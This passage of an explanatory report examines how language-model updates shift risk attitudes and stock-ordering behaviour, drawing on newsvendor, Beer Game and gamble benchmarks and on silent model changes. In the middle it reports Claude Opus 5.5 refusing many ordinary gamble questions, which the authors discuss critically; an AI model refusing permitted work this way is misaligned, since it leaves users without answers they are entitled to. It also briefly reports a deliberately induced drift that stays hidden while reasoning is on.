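or when k is below about 2.4. A shop that cared so little about stockouts could reasonably prefer DeepSeek. This is a simplification, because the benchmark charges for each unit owed and not for each period with a stockout. Under the benchmark's actual costs, DeepSeek's results were more than twice as expensive as GPT-4.1's. That could mean that it undervalued shortages or that it planned badly, and two averages can't settle which.

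Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each order was from the best one in hindsight. GPT-4.1 and Qwen had almost the same stockout rate, but their distances were 467 and 608, respectively. The distance is a good measure of skill, but it can't show a preference for ordering too much or too little, because 50 units too many counts the same as 50 too few.

Stockouts fell from 46 per cent of periods with GPT-4o to 25 per cent with GPT-4.1. Stock also fell, which suggests better planning, though someone switching models could easily mistake the drop in stockouts for a new dislike of shortages. A change in preference would be much more plausible if stock had risen while stockouts fell.

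### The Beer Game

Suppliers may use agents too, so one agent's mistaken orders can become part of the demand that another has to meet. The Beer Game, a business-school exercise from the 1960s, simulates a supply chain with four players: a factory at the top, then a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer. Each week, players order from the next one up the chain. Shipments typically take two weeks, the players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy. Players pay for the stock they hold and for orders they haven't yet filled, and their shared goal is to keep the chain's total cost low.

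A small rise in consumer demand usually causes larger and larger swings in orders further up the supply chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect. Neglecting stock in transit makes the effect worse. For example, a retailer that forgets about beer already on its way orders the same beer again, and the wholesaler mistakes the extra order for real demand.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles in a supply chain to language models. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut the chain's total cost by 70 per cent, and replacing Llama 3.3 70B with the newer Llama 4 Maverick 17B cut it by 82 per cent. These reductions are not evidence about the models' preferences, because total cost combines the cost of holding stock with the cost of unfilled orders, and a chain that stops overreacting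 can reduce both.

Newer models still make the classic mistake of giving too little weight to stock in transit. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Total cost was 12 per cent lower with GPT-5 and 35 per cent lower with DeepSeek-R1, and orders became less variable in both cases. But a sensible player should cut its order by as much for a unit in transit as for a unit on the shelf, and none of the teams did, even those made up entirely of GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1. Ignoring stock in transit leads to repeated over-ordering, which an observer could easily mistake for a fear of shortages.

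When Jiang and colleagues gave the stronger model to only one player above the retailer, that player's costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. A wholesaler that checked only its own costs would have judged the update a success.

Results also varied widely between identical runs. Long and colleagues played the 25-week game 30 times with each model, always with the same consumer demand. GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. The standard deviation was 45 per cent of the average for GPT-5 mini, 52 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 26 per cent for Qwen-3 4B. Qwen-3 4B, a much smaller model, also had the lowest average cost of the three, at 1,585. With a spread like GPT-5 mini's, two runs of the same model would typically differ by about half the average cost. Someone who compared one run before an update with one run after it could therefore see a large change even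 if the model hadn't changed.

Orders still differed between runs when Long and colleagues fixed consumer demand at 4 units every week, so demand wasn't the source of this variation. The differences grew over time and further up the supply chain, and Long and colleagues call this growth in instability the "agent bullwhip". Asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer didn't help.

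They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy and that random variation in their answers isn't the main problem. The errors with stock in transit make this plausible. But a model almost evenly split between two orders could give a different majority answer in each run, and one early difference changes the stock and backlog that every later decision depends on.

Random error is harder to deal with over many periods than in the newsvendor problem, where the owner can repeat an identical task and let errors in both directions roughly cancel. An order that is too small can cause a stockout and one that is too large leaves a surplus, so erratic ordering tends to increase both. Averaging over more runs gives a more precise estimate of stock and stockouts, but it does not remove the effect of erratic ordering from either figure.

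## Whether attitudes to risk differ between model versions

In simple gambles, attitudes to risk differ between model versions, sometimes greatly. Almost every direct comparison of versions has used such gambles, where each choice stands alone and late deliveries and accumulating mistakes don't complicate the results. Most of the newest models make choices that come close to maximizing expected value, as a risk-neutral agent would, but a few recent ones have become more cautious. It is much less certain that the same updates would shift a shop's stock orders in the same direction.

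### How to measure a certainty equivalent

Suppose an agent can take a fixed number of tokens (play money) or toss a coin for 20 tokens or nothing. The toss is worth 10 tokens on average. A risk-neutral agent would toss the coin rather than take 9 tokens, but would take 11 rather than toss. A risk-averse agent might settle for 8. If the fixed amount is raised step by step, the amount at which the agent switches from tossing to taking the tokens is its certainty equivalent.

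Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) used this method at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They offered the model sure amounts of every whole number of tokens from 5 to 15 and repeated each offer 50 times. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of times the model took the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

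A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 on this test if it settles ties by taking the sure amount. It tosses the coin when offered 9 tokens and takes the sure amount when offered 10, so the curve crosses halfway between them. A model that valued the toss at 9.2 tokens would get the same score, so the test can miss slight caution.

### The move towards expected value

For OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1 would have given up about a quarter of the toss's average value to avoid the risk, while GPT-5.6 was as close to risk-neutral as the test can measure.

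The smaller models changed less steadily. The mini model went from 7.23 to 10.02 tokens in one step, between the GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 generations. The smallest model became more cautious, going from 8.97 tokens at the start to 7.06 with GPT-5.4. It too then came within half a token of neutral with GPT-5.6. A shop using one of the cheaper models could therefore have ended up with a bolder or a more cautious agent, depending on when it updated.

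Answers also became more consistent. The "stability" scores that Mikaelson and colleagues report measure spread, so a higher score means a less stable model. They misread their own scale when they call Claude Opus 5 more stable than its rivals. It scored 0.31 tokens, and no other current model they tested scored above 0.04. Showing Opus 5 all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved its certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens, nearly as much as the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1.

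The two trends probably have the same cause. A model that acts on the expected value it calculates will be risk-neutral and will give the same answer however the question is worded. Early models came closer to risk-neutral when the prompt let them write out their reasoning or see the options side by side, both of which make the calculation easier.

Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using 21 scenarios that ranged from token games to decisions about crops, medical treatments and a pension fund. Two other AI models read the explanations for 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value. In these, the older models had usually calculated the expected value correctly but often gave the scenario's story more weight. Among choices that did follow expected value, the share of explanations that ignored the story rose from 35 per cent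 with GPT-4o to 93 per cent with GPT-5.6. This evidence is suggestive, because a model's explanation can differ from what actually produced its choice, but it fits the choices well.

A model's type may affect its attitude to risk more than its release date does. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 models with those of an agent that always maximises its expected payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Related pairs of open models differed in the same way, and training in mathematical reasoning seemed to account for most of the difference. An update from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 replaces a conversational model with a reasoning model. A shop that switched between the two types might see just as large a change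 even if both models were the same age.

### Models that went the other way

The story affected the choices of the older Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models in 5 to 13 of the 21 scenarios, and those of the newer models in at most one. The exception was the pension fund, for which GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash strongly preferred the safer investment.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was more cautious about bare gambles than its predecessor, GLM-4.6. It was the only newer model that didn't choose the option with the higher expected value more often than its predecessor did. GLM-5.2 valued a coin toss for $400 or nothing at about $65, while GPT-5.6 valued it at about $190.

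Llama 4 Maverick was also more cautious about bare gambles than Llama 3.3. But when the gambles came with a story, the two models behaved much alike in 15 of the 19 scenarios where the researchers could compare them. Testing only bare gambles would have shown a shift that hardly appeared in more realistic decisions.

Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in 6 of the 13 realistic scenarios. When deciding for the pension fund, it acknowledged that the riskier investment had a higher expected return, but chose the safer one because the fund owes retirees fixed sums and would struggle to make up a shortfall. This is a sensible argument that many pension trustees would accept. Departing from expected value isn't necessarily a mistake, but it does make the model's behaviour harder to predict from its choices about a coin toss.

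Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, often refused to choose. It refused up to a third of the questions in some bare gambles and every question in some token games it played for itself, whereas Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750. Mikaelson and colleagues describe this as more extreme risk aversion. However, in a scenario about an AI system's autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option came first. Their description is doubtful because an attitude to risk shouldn't depend on the order of the options. If a shop counted each refusal as an order of zero, such a model would look extremely averse to leftover stock.

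Even the models that seem neutral become more cautious as the sums grow. In a separate test, the gamble paid 0.5 or 1.5 times its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The last two columns of the table show how far the certainty equivalent fell below that average. The first two columns give the value of the original coin toss, in tokens, when the model played for itself and for a person.

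| Model | Playing for itself | Playing for a person | Shortfall at $10 | Shortfall at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | None | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | About 10% | About 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | Under 4% | Under 4% |

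Llama's steady results are puzzling because, in the bare gambles, it became more cautious as the average value rose from $4 to $200. The prompt in the test with larger sums included the gamble's expected value and a request for reasoning, which may explain the difference. If so, a few words in the instructions can affect an agent's attitude to risk as much as the choice of model.

### When only one part of an attitude changes

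"Attitude to risk" covers several things that an update can change separately. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 a series of 90 choices between a sure number of points and a gamble. Each model played 30 times. The researchers then fitted a version of prospect theory in which the value of a gamble is

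½ × gain^α − ½ × λ × loss^α.

The parameter α measures risk aversion. When α is below 1, each extra point is worth less than the one before. The parameter λ is again the weight on losses. Of the three other parameters, one allows for random choices, and two allow for a tendency to accept or refuse gambles whatever the amounts, one for gains and one for losses.

Gambling became more frequent from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and again to GPT-4.1, which gambled about as often as a group of 747 people. Loss aversion fell over the series, and GPT-4.1 gave losses the same weight as gains, or even less. When only gains were at stake, GPT-4.1 also tended to accept gambles whatever the amounts, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o had tended to refuse them. But α, the measure of risk aversion, did not change significantly (p = 0.074). With 30 runs per model, the study could have missed a moderate change, but its results are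 not good evidence that risk aversion itself fell.

A test that involves no losses cannot detect a change in λ, the weight an agent gives to losses. Suppose an update lowers λ from 2 to 1 and leaves α at 1. The model values the coin toss for 20 tokens or nothing at 10 tokens both before and after the update. In the standard ordering task, however, it orders 212 of the high-margin product and 48 of the low-margin one before the update, and 225 and 75 after it, so its low-margin order rises by more than half.

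A change in α would change a model's certainty equivalent for the coin toss. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent of 7.57 corresponds to an α of about 0.71, and GPT-5.1's 9.29 to about 0.90. This rise came after the last model that Wang and colleagues tested, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Versions can also differ in how much the wording of a choice affects them. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often models took the safe option when the same choice was worded as a gain or as a loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both took it every time with the gain wording. With the loss wording, GPT-4o took it 59 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 only 38 per cent. This difference nearly disappeared when four information cards were available, as the loss-wording figures rose to 94 and 96 per cent.

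### Why some studies seem to disagree

Earlier updates sometimes made models much more cautious. In a framing experiment in *AI biases work* (2024), GPT-3.5 chose the risky option 85 per cent of the time and GPT-4 chose it 3 per cent. But Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in how often those two models gambled. The size of the shift depends heavily on the task, even between the same two models.

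*A Manager and an AI Walk Into a Bar* (Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 common human biases. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on problems with a definite mathematical answer but was more biased on questions of preference. *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), a summary by the paper's publisher, INFORMS, adds that ChatGPT tended to avoid risk even when riskier choices might have had better results.

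*Behavioral Economics of AI* found the same contrast across four families of models. Claude 3 Opus usually gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one.

However, a model can also become more willing to gamble as its answers become more human-like. One of the six questions first gives the model $1,000 and offers either another $500 for certain or an even chance of another $1,000. A second version gives it $2,000 and offers either a certain loss of $500 or an even chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the choice is between ending with $1,500 and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure gain but gamble on the loss. The paper classes the sure option in both versions as the rational answer, although this is how a consistently risk-averse agent would choose, and a risk-neutral agent would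 have no preference. A model that moved from the "rational" answer to the human one would still take the sure gain but would now gamble on the loss.

Differences in the models' release dates explain much of the remaining disagreement. The "advanced" models in these two studies were GPT-4 and its contemporaries, such as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Among OpenAI's full-size models, most of the shift towards maximising expected value came later, between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Models may well have become more human-like at first and then moved closer to maximising expected value.

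In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models in June 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found all of them risk-averse. Each model chose between two investment portfolios, described by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how much returns vary). Buchanan and Foster then estimated how much extra return each model required for extra risk. By their estimates, to give up a portfolio with a 5 per cent return and a standard deviation of 10 per cent for one with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, GPT-4o would need a return of about 7.3 per cent and GPT-4o mini about 6.3 per cent. Because the models were all tested in the same month, test dates can't fully explain these results.

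Buchanan and Foster excluded models that reason at length before answering and made the others reply with a single letter, which left little room for calculation. They also asked about investments, a subject on which training data contains plenty of advice to be careful. The pension fund was the only scenario in which GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash became strongly risk-averse, so the subject alone could account for some of the caution. GPT-4o was risk-averse in both studies. Most likely, newer reasoning models are close to neutral on plain numerical gambles, while quick answers and financial decisions still make models more cautious.

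### Reasoning from gambles to orders

Suppose the bakery replaces GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.6. The coin toss suggests that the new agent will be less cautious, so it should order more sandwiches at every margin. This prediction depends on several assumptions.

Comparing model versions with the coin toss assumes that it measures an attitude to risk. Opus 5's answer varied by 1.46 tokens depending on the layout of the question, so a single test of that model is weak evidence. Mikaelson and colleagues also point out that an agent may prefer a sure amount because it has little use for more, even if it doesn't dislike risk.

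The model's attitude to risk must also carry over from its play money to the owner's real money. In the original prompt, the model was to receive the tokens itself. When the tokens belonged to a person and were worth $10 each, the certainty equivalent fell by 1.42 tokens for Kimi K3, 1.20 for Opus 5 and 1.06 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but did not change for GPT-5.6. Tests in which the model acts for someone else, with sums close to those the shop deals in, are therefore a better guide for a shop owner.

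The bakery's agent also has less certain information than it would for a coin toss, because it sees past sales but not the odds. Ge and colleagues gave models either stated odds or a record of 20 or 100 past outcomes. All the leading models moved away from expected value when given the record. The effect was modest for most reasoning models and large for conversational ones. A version that looks risk-neutral when it knows the odds may be less so when it has to estimate them from past sales.

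The agent must also take its costs into account when deciding how much to order. If it orders roughly the same amount whatever the margin, as GPT-4o did when Liu and colleagues left out the formula, its orders will be weak evidence of its attitude to risk.

The value an agent puts on a coin toss doesn't determine how many sandwiches it will order. An agent that considers only the worst 80 per cent of outcomes values the toss at 7.5 tokens, almost exactly GPT-4.1's figure of 7.57. In the standard task it orders 180 of the high-margin product and 60 of the low-margin one, as the bakery's old model did. An agent that has constant absolute risk aversion and values a token as much as a franc can also match GPT-4.1's figure, but only if it is so averse to risk that it would order about 10 of the high-margin product and 7 of the low-margin one.

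Finally, the shop's instructions must not introduce a stronger reason for caution. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote scenarios that stated a drastic consequence for a low result, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Models could be cautious in these cases, and rewording the prompt hardly changed their choices. A bankruptcy warning like the one in the San Francisco shop's instructions might keep orders low under both an old and a new model, even if the two made different choices about bets on coin tosses.

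There is some evidence that measured attitudes to risk can predict orders. In *A Note on Risk-Aversion of Informed Newsvendors* (2017), people's separately measured attitudes to risk correlated with their orders, and basic information about the task seemed to be enough for them to act on those attitudes. Chen and colleagues rewrote standard bias questions as inventory problems and found that the GPT models' answers stayed fairly consistent. This shows that a change of subject need not change a model's answer, but answering a reworded question is much easier than turning an attitude to risk into an order quantity.

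A rough check with published results is less encouraging, because gambles would have wrongly predicted which of two models stocked more. In Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles, where a score of 0.5 is neutral and lower scores mean more caution, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.46 and GPT-4o only 0.17. DeepSeek-V3 should therefore have ordered more of a high-margin product. In AIM-Bench it ordered less, the equivalent of 122 units against 150 to 156 for GPT-4o, when the best order was 225. However, the two studies used different prompts and perhaps different snapshots of the models, and a comparison of two models is too small to settle the question.

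A direct test would be to give a model the same ordering tasks before and after an update, at both high and low margins. No published study appears to have done this to measure a change in attitude to risk. In the nearest comparison, by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o without the formula ordered much like the older GPT-4. Feng and colleagues also tested two successive versions of Claude Sonnet, but their graphs don't allow an exact comparison.

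AIM-Bench's results imply that GPT-4.1 would order 195 of the standard high-margin product, about 40 more than GPT-4o. The larger order could reflect a bolder attitude to risk, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gambled more and was less averse to losses. It could also reflect better use of the costs. AIM-Bench has no low-margin results that could separate the two explanations. The Beer Game studies compare successive models, but they mainly report costs and the variability of orders.

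### An update that looks bold and timid at once

Suppose the bakery's agent orders as GPT-4o did without the formula, and an update then makes it apply the textbook rule perfectly. Its responsiveness would rise from 0.05 to 1.

| Product | Old order | New order | Implied cost of a missed sale relative to a leftover | Expected daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High margin | 176 | 225 | From 1.4 to 3 | From 968 to 1,017 francs |
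| Low margin | 169 | 75 | From 1.3 to 0.33 | From −60 to 114 francs |

With the new model, orders for the high-margin sandwich rose by 28 per cent, while orders for the low-margin sandwich fell by more than half. A simple change in risk aversion can't explain both movements, because lower risk aversion raises both orders in this task and higher risk aversion lowers both. Someone who watched only the high-margin sandwich would conclude that the new model was bolder, or more worried about turning customers away, and someone who watched only the low-margin sandwich would conclude the opposite.

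The total amount of stock ordered doesn't reliably show whether the attitude to risk has changed, because it depends on what the shop sells. With one high-margin and one low-margin product, the total falls from 345 to 300 after the update, which looks cautious. With two high-margin products and one low-margin product, it rises from 521 to 525, and the owner might think nothing had changed.

The owner would also draw the wrong conclusion from the gambles here. If the old model was GPT-4o and the new one GPT-5.6, the gambles would correctly show a large move from caution towards neutrality. So the owner would expect larger orders of both products and might think the 94 missing low-margin sandwiches were a fault. But the level has changed only from 0.07 to 0. Nearly all of the change in orders comes from the new model's use of the margins, and the shop makes 223 francs more a day on the two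 products.

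## How a change can go unnoticed

The owner can compare the bakery's orders before and after an update only if they know that the model changed. The provider may have replaced the model without changing its name, or announced the update without mentioning attitudes to risk. The daily accounts may also show nothing unusual, because a different stock policy can earn almost the same profit.

### Names that move and names that stay fixed

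A program requests a model by name. The name can refer to a snapshot, which is a nominally fixed version often identified by a date, or it can be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the alias chat-latest, which points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced it in May 2026 and had announced five updates to it by late November. A shop using that alias would have had a different model placing its orders after each update, without changing its own program. OpenAI recommends other names for business use.

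Google Cloud offers aliases that move to each new stable version of Gemini. Companies that run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud can choose to be switched to every new default version, to be switched only when their current version retires, or never to be switched, in which case the agent stops working at retirement. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, but customers can miss it. One customer who asked on Microsoft Q&A (2026) about an automatic upgrade learned that the upgrade was expected behaviour.

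Anthropic's model names are easy to misread because the naming rule has changed. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights (the numbers set by training) and configuration behind a snapshot's name never change.

An agent's orders depend on more than the model's weights. A router decides where to send each request, safety classifiers check it, and sampling logic picks each word from the model's probabilities. Anthropic can change all of these without changing the model's name, and acknowledges that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Bug fixes can also change behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised customers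 who send images to rerun their tests. An agent that uses one of these models to count stock from photographs of the shelves could have started ordering differently after the fix, even if its attitude to risk had not changed.

Default settings may matter more. GPT-5 reasoned at a medium level by default, GPT-5.1 did not reason by default, and GPT-5.5 returned to medium. A bakery that moved through these models without setting a level would have switched its agent's reasoning off and later back on. In AIM-Bench, a prompt that encouraged deliberate thinking cut Qwen's bias towards average demand by nearly two thirds, so a switch like this could easily change a shop's orders.

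Changing the reasoning setting can also reveal a change caused by an earlier update. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, retrained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the share rose. Kaplan measured traits such as self-interest, not attitudes to risk, and caused the shift on purpose. Still, an agent could similarly pass every check after an update, then begin ordering differently months later when the shop turns reasoning down to save money.

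A fixed snapshot only postpones the change of model, because providers retire old versions. Microsoft tells its customers that a "set-and-forget" approach is not viable. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get only two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives at least 60 days. In 2026 Anthropic retired all three models that had run the San Francisco shop, the last on 30 November. The original GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini snapshots are due to shut down on 11 December.

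Requests to a retired model normally fail, which is hard to miss, but by then it is too late to test what the old model would have ordered. OpenAI and Anthropic e-mail customers who are still using a model before they retire it. If the bakery rents its agent from a software firm, the e-mail goes to that firm, which may replace the model without telling the bakery.

### Repeating a test under the same name

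The best-known evidence that a model can change under the same name is now dated. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and, according to Kaplan's summary, found large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions twice, and the answers differed in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases. A difference between versions counts as a change only if it is larger than this kind of variation. Kaplan also cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and co-authors, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can reassign to newer versions. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

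Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, showed no statistically significant drift in how product features affected their choices between early August and late September 2025. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested both models at each date for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, using a mock online store in which an agent chooses one of eight products. They varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels at random, and estimated how strongly each feature affected the choice.

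Being in the top row of the page multiplied the odds that Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose a product by about 1.4 in August and about 1.9 in September. The change was more than five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's sensitivity to price also fell a little, by about twice the standard error, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance among so many estimates. Allouah and colleagues don't identify the cause.

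These results suggest that drift over a couple of months is possible but not routine. They also concern which product an agent buys, not how many units it orders when demand is uncertain, and a preference for products in the top row has no obvious link to a reluctance to be left with unsold stock.

Small differences can appear even when nobody has changed anything. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) notes that identical requests can produce different answers even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick its most probable word. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they process at the same time. If two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that may change the rest of the answer. This could change a single order from 200 to 210, but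 it is unlikely to explain a lasting tendency to order more or to order less.

### A snapshot that gave opposite results

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports a far larger change in a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, which should have stayed fixed. Another model answered questions using strategies such as drawing analogies or citing evidence. GPT-4o judged each answer against one written with a standard strategy, and a program then made winning strategies more likely to be used again and losing ones less likely. Liu measured how much the preferences learned on one kind of task affected those learned on another, with 0 meaning no effect. The measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 but was exactly 0 in all eight runs in June, with the same snapshot name and procedure.

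The difference between the two batches is much too large to be chance, so something changed between them. Liu concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation, but the model is only one of several things that could have changed.

The exact zeros are suspicious. The program picks strategies at random and adjusts their weights after each comparison, so separate runs should end with somewhat different weights even if the judge has no preferences. We would expect a score of exactly 0 in every run if the weights never moved, perhaps because GPT-4o's replies failed to arrive or the program couldn't read them. In another of Liu's tests with GPT-4o, both the concentration of the weights and the accuracy were zero, and Liu excluded that result as a data artefact.

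Another possible cause is api2d, the intermediary service through which Liu reached GPT-4o. Such a service could alter a request or send it to a different model. On 27 June, a test that requested the same snapshot by name through another service, DMXAPI, showed a strong effect again. Liu describes this in one place as a test of the official API, but writes in another that the official API was not tested. A changed snapshot could explain all of this only if OpenAI changed it and then changed it back within weeks. OpenAI's changelog has no entry about that snapshot in May or June, though an unannounced change wouldn't appear there.

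A technical fault is therefore more likely than a changed model, although Liu's results can't rule out either. Both could make the bakery's orders wrong, but if failed replies have turned into orders of zero, the owner needs to repair the connection. Adjusting the agent's attitude to leftovers would add a second error.

### What release notes leave out

When a provider does announce an update, the notes mostly describe what the new model can do and how to connect to it. The improvements OpenAI listed for GPT-5.2 included following instructions, writing code and creating spreadsheets. In the entry for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns developers about reasoning levels, tools and the loss of the temperature setting. No entry from March 2025 to November 2026 describes how a model chooses between a safe option and a risky one. Yet over that period, OpenAI's full-size models went from clearly risk-averse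 to nearly risk-neutral in simple gambles.

Kaplan lists the harmful traits that developers check for in safety tests before a release, such as deception, power seeking, flattery of the user and willingness to carry out dangerous requests. An agent that had become more reluctant to risk being left with stale sandwiches would pass all of these tests. A shop is therefore unlikely to find the information it needs in the system card, a developer's longer report on how it tested a model.

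Developers aren't necessarily hiding anything. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in some realistic scenarios and not in others, so no single sentence about risk would have described it correctly. A note that GPT-5.6 was closer to risk-neutral than GPT-4o would have been true, but it could have misled the bakery about its stock orders.

A more useful announcement would report the model's choices on a standard task. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that show how each release of a shopping agent responds to price, ratings, labels and position, so people can compare releases. A stock-ordering version could show each release's level and responsiveness, with and without the costs in the prompt.

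### Why profit hardly moves

Suppose an update cuts the agent's order of the high-margin sandwich from the best quantity, 225, to 200. If demand is uniform between 0 and 300, the shop sells an average of q − q²/600 sandwiches. At a price of 12 francs and a cost of 3, its expected profit is

12(q − q²/600) − 3q = 9q − q²/50.

As before, the cut barely lowers expected profit, but the other daily figures change much more.

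| Daily figure | Order of 225 | Order of 200 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | 1,012.50 francs | 1,000 francs | −1.2% |
| Standard deviation of profit | 893 francs | 800 francs | −10% |
| Chance of running out | 25% | 33% | Up by a third |
| Average missed sales | 9.4 | 16.7 | +78% |
| Average leftovers | 84.4 | 66.7 | −21% |
| Spending on stock | 675 francs | 600 francs | −11% |

Profit barely changes because the smaller order loses about 66 francs a day in missed margin but saves about 53 francs on leftovers. At an order of 200, one more sandwich would add only 1 franc to expected profit, and this gain falls to zero by 225. The 25 sandwiches left out of the order would therefore have added an average of half a franc each to expected profit.

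An order of q sandwiches has an expected profit (q − 225)²/50 francs below the maximum. An order 5 sandwiches away from 225 therefore costs half a franc a day, and one 50 away costs 50 francs. Differences in demand from day to day make profit vary by 800 to 900 francs, so even a comparison of the full year before the update with the full year after it would probably fail to reveal a loss of 12.50 francs a day.

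An owner who looked beyond profit would be more likely to notice the change. The bakery would sell out on about 30 more days a year, and its supplier's bill would immediately fall by a ninth. The easiest figure to check is the order itself, which the agent records every evening.

The change in the bakery's original update is even harder to notice. The new model raised the order of the low-margin sandwich from 60 to 90. Those quantities are equally far from the best order of 75, so expected profit is 108 francs in both cases, and no amount of data on average profit could reveal the change. But average leftovers rise from 6 to 13.5 sandwiches a day, and the chance of running out falls from 80 to 70 per cent.

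However, profit is flat only near the best order. If the agent already orders 180 of the high-margin sandwich, cutting another 25 costs 57.50 francs a day, compared with 12.50 for cutting 25 from the best order. Ordering 25 too few of the low-margin sandwich also costs 12.50 francs a day, but this matters more because that sandwich earns less, and the loss is 11 per cent of its best expected profit.

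### When a small shift matters

An owner might reasonably ignore a loss of 1.2 per cent on one sandwich, but has less reason to if the same model orders everything in the shop. Suppose a hundred people each order one product, all with the same prices and demand as the high-margin sandwich, and each person is equally likely to order 25 too many or 25 too few. Their errors largely offset each other, and the shop's total order typically misses the ideal 22,500 units by about 250. If one model orders 25 too few of every product, the total is 2,500 units short.

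Each product loses 12.50 francs in both cases, so expected profit is the same. But customers who want several products will notice a shortfall that affects all of them. If demand for each product is independent, the chance that five given products are all still in stock at closing time falls from 24 per cent to 13 per cent when the agent orders 200 of each instead of 225.

Ang and colleagues describe a similar danger in investment. Their system uses 21 agents that build portfolios in different ways, and they warn that errors from a shared language model could turn this apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". Many of the agents call conventional optimisation programs, which limits the problem, but a shop where the model chooses every order doesn't have this protection.

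Shortages can also harm customers in ways that the shop's accounts don't record. Suppose the product is a medicine with the same prices and demand, and each customer who leaves without it suffers harm worth 50 francs. Cutting the order from 225 to 200 costs the shop 12.50 francs a day and does its customers about 365 francs of harm. Even cutting the order by one unit, which costs the shop 2 centimes, adds more than 12 francs of harm. A small cut costs the shop little because its best order already balances its own costs. The shop didn't count the harm to customers when it chose that order, so they bear the full effect of even the first unit cut.

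Such a change can also affect suppliers. The bakery's supplier loses 75 francs of sales a day, six times what the bakery loses in profit. If the update had raised orders instead, the supplier would have sold more and food waste would have increased.

All of these effects grow when many firms use the same model. A customer who finds one bakery sold out can normally try the next. If two bakeries each order 225 and their demand is independent, both run out on about 6 per cent of days. If one of them cuts its order to 200, the figure rises to 8 per cent, and if both do, to 11 per cent. A wholesaler that serves hundreds of such shops would see orders drop by a ninth at once and might mistake this for a fall in consumer demand. The Beer Game studies show how easily a supply chain of agents can amplify such a mistake.

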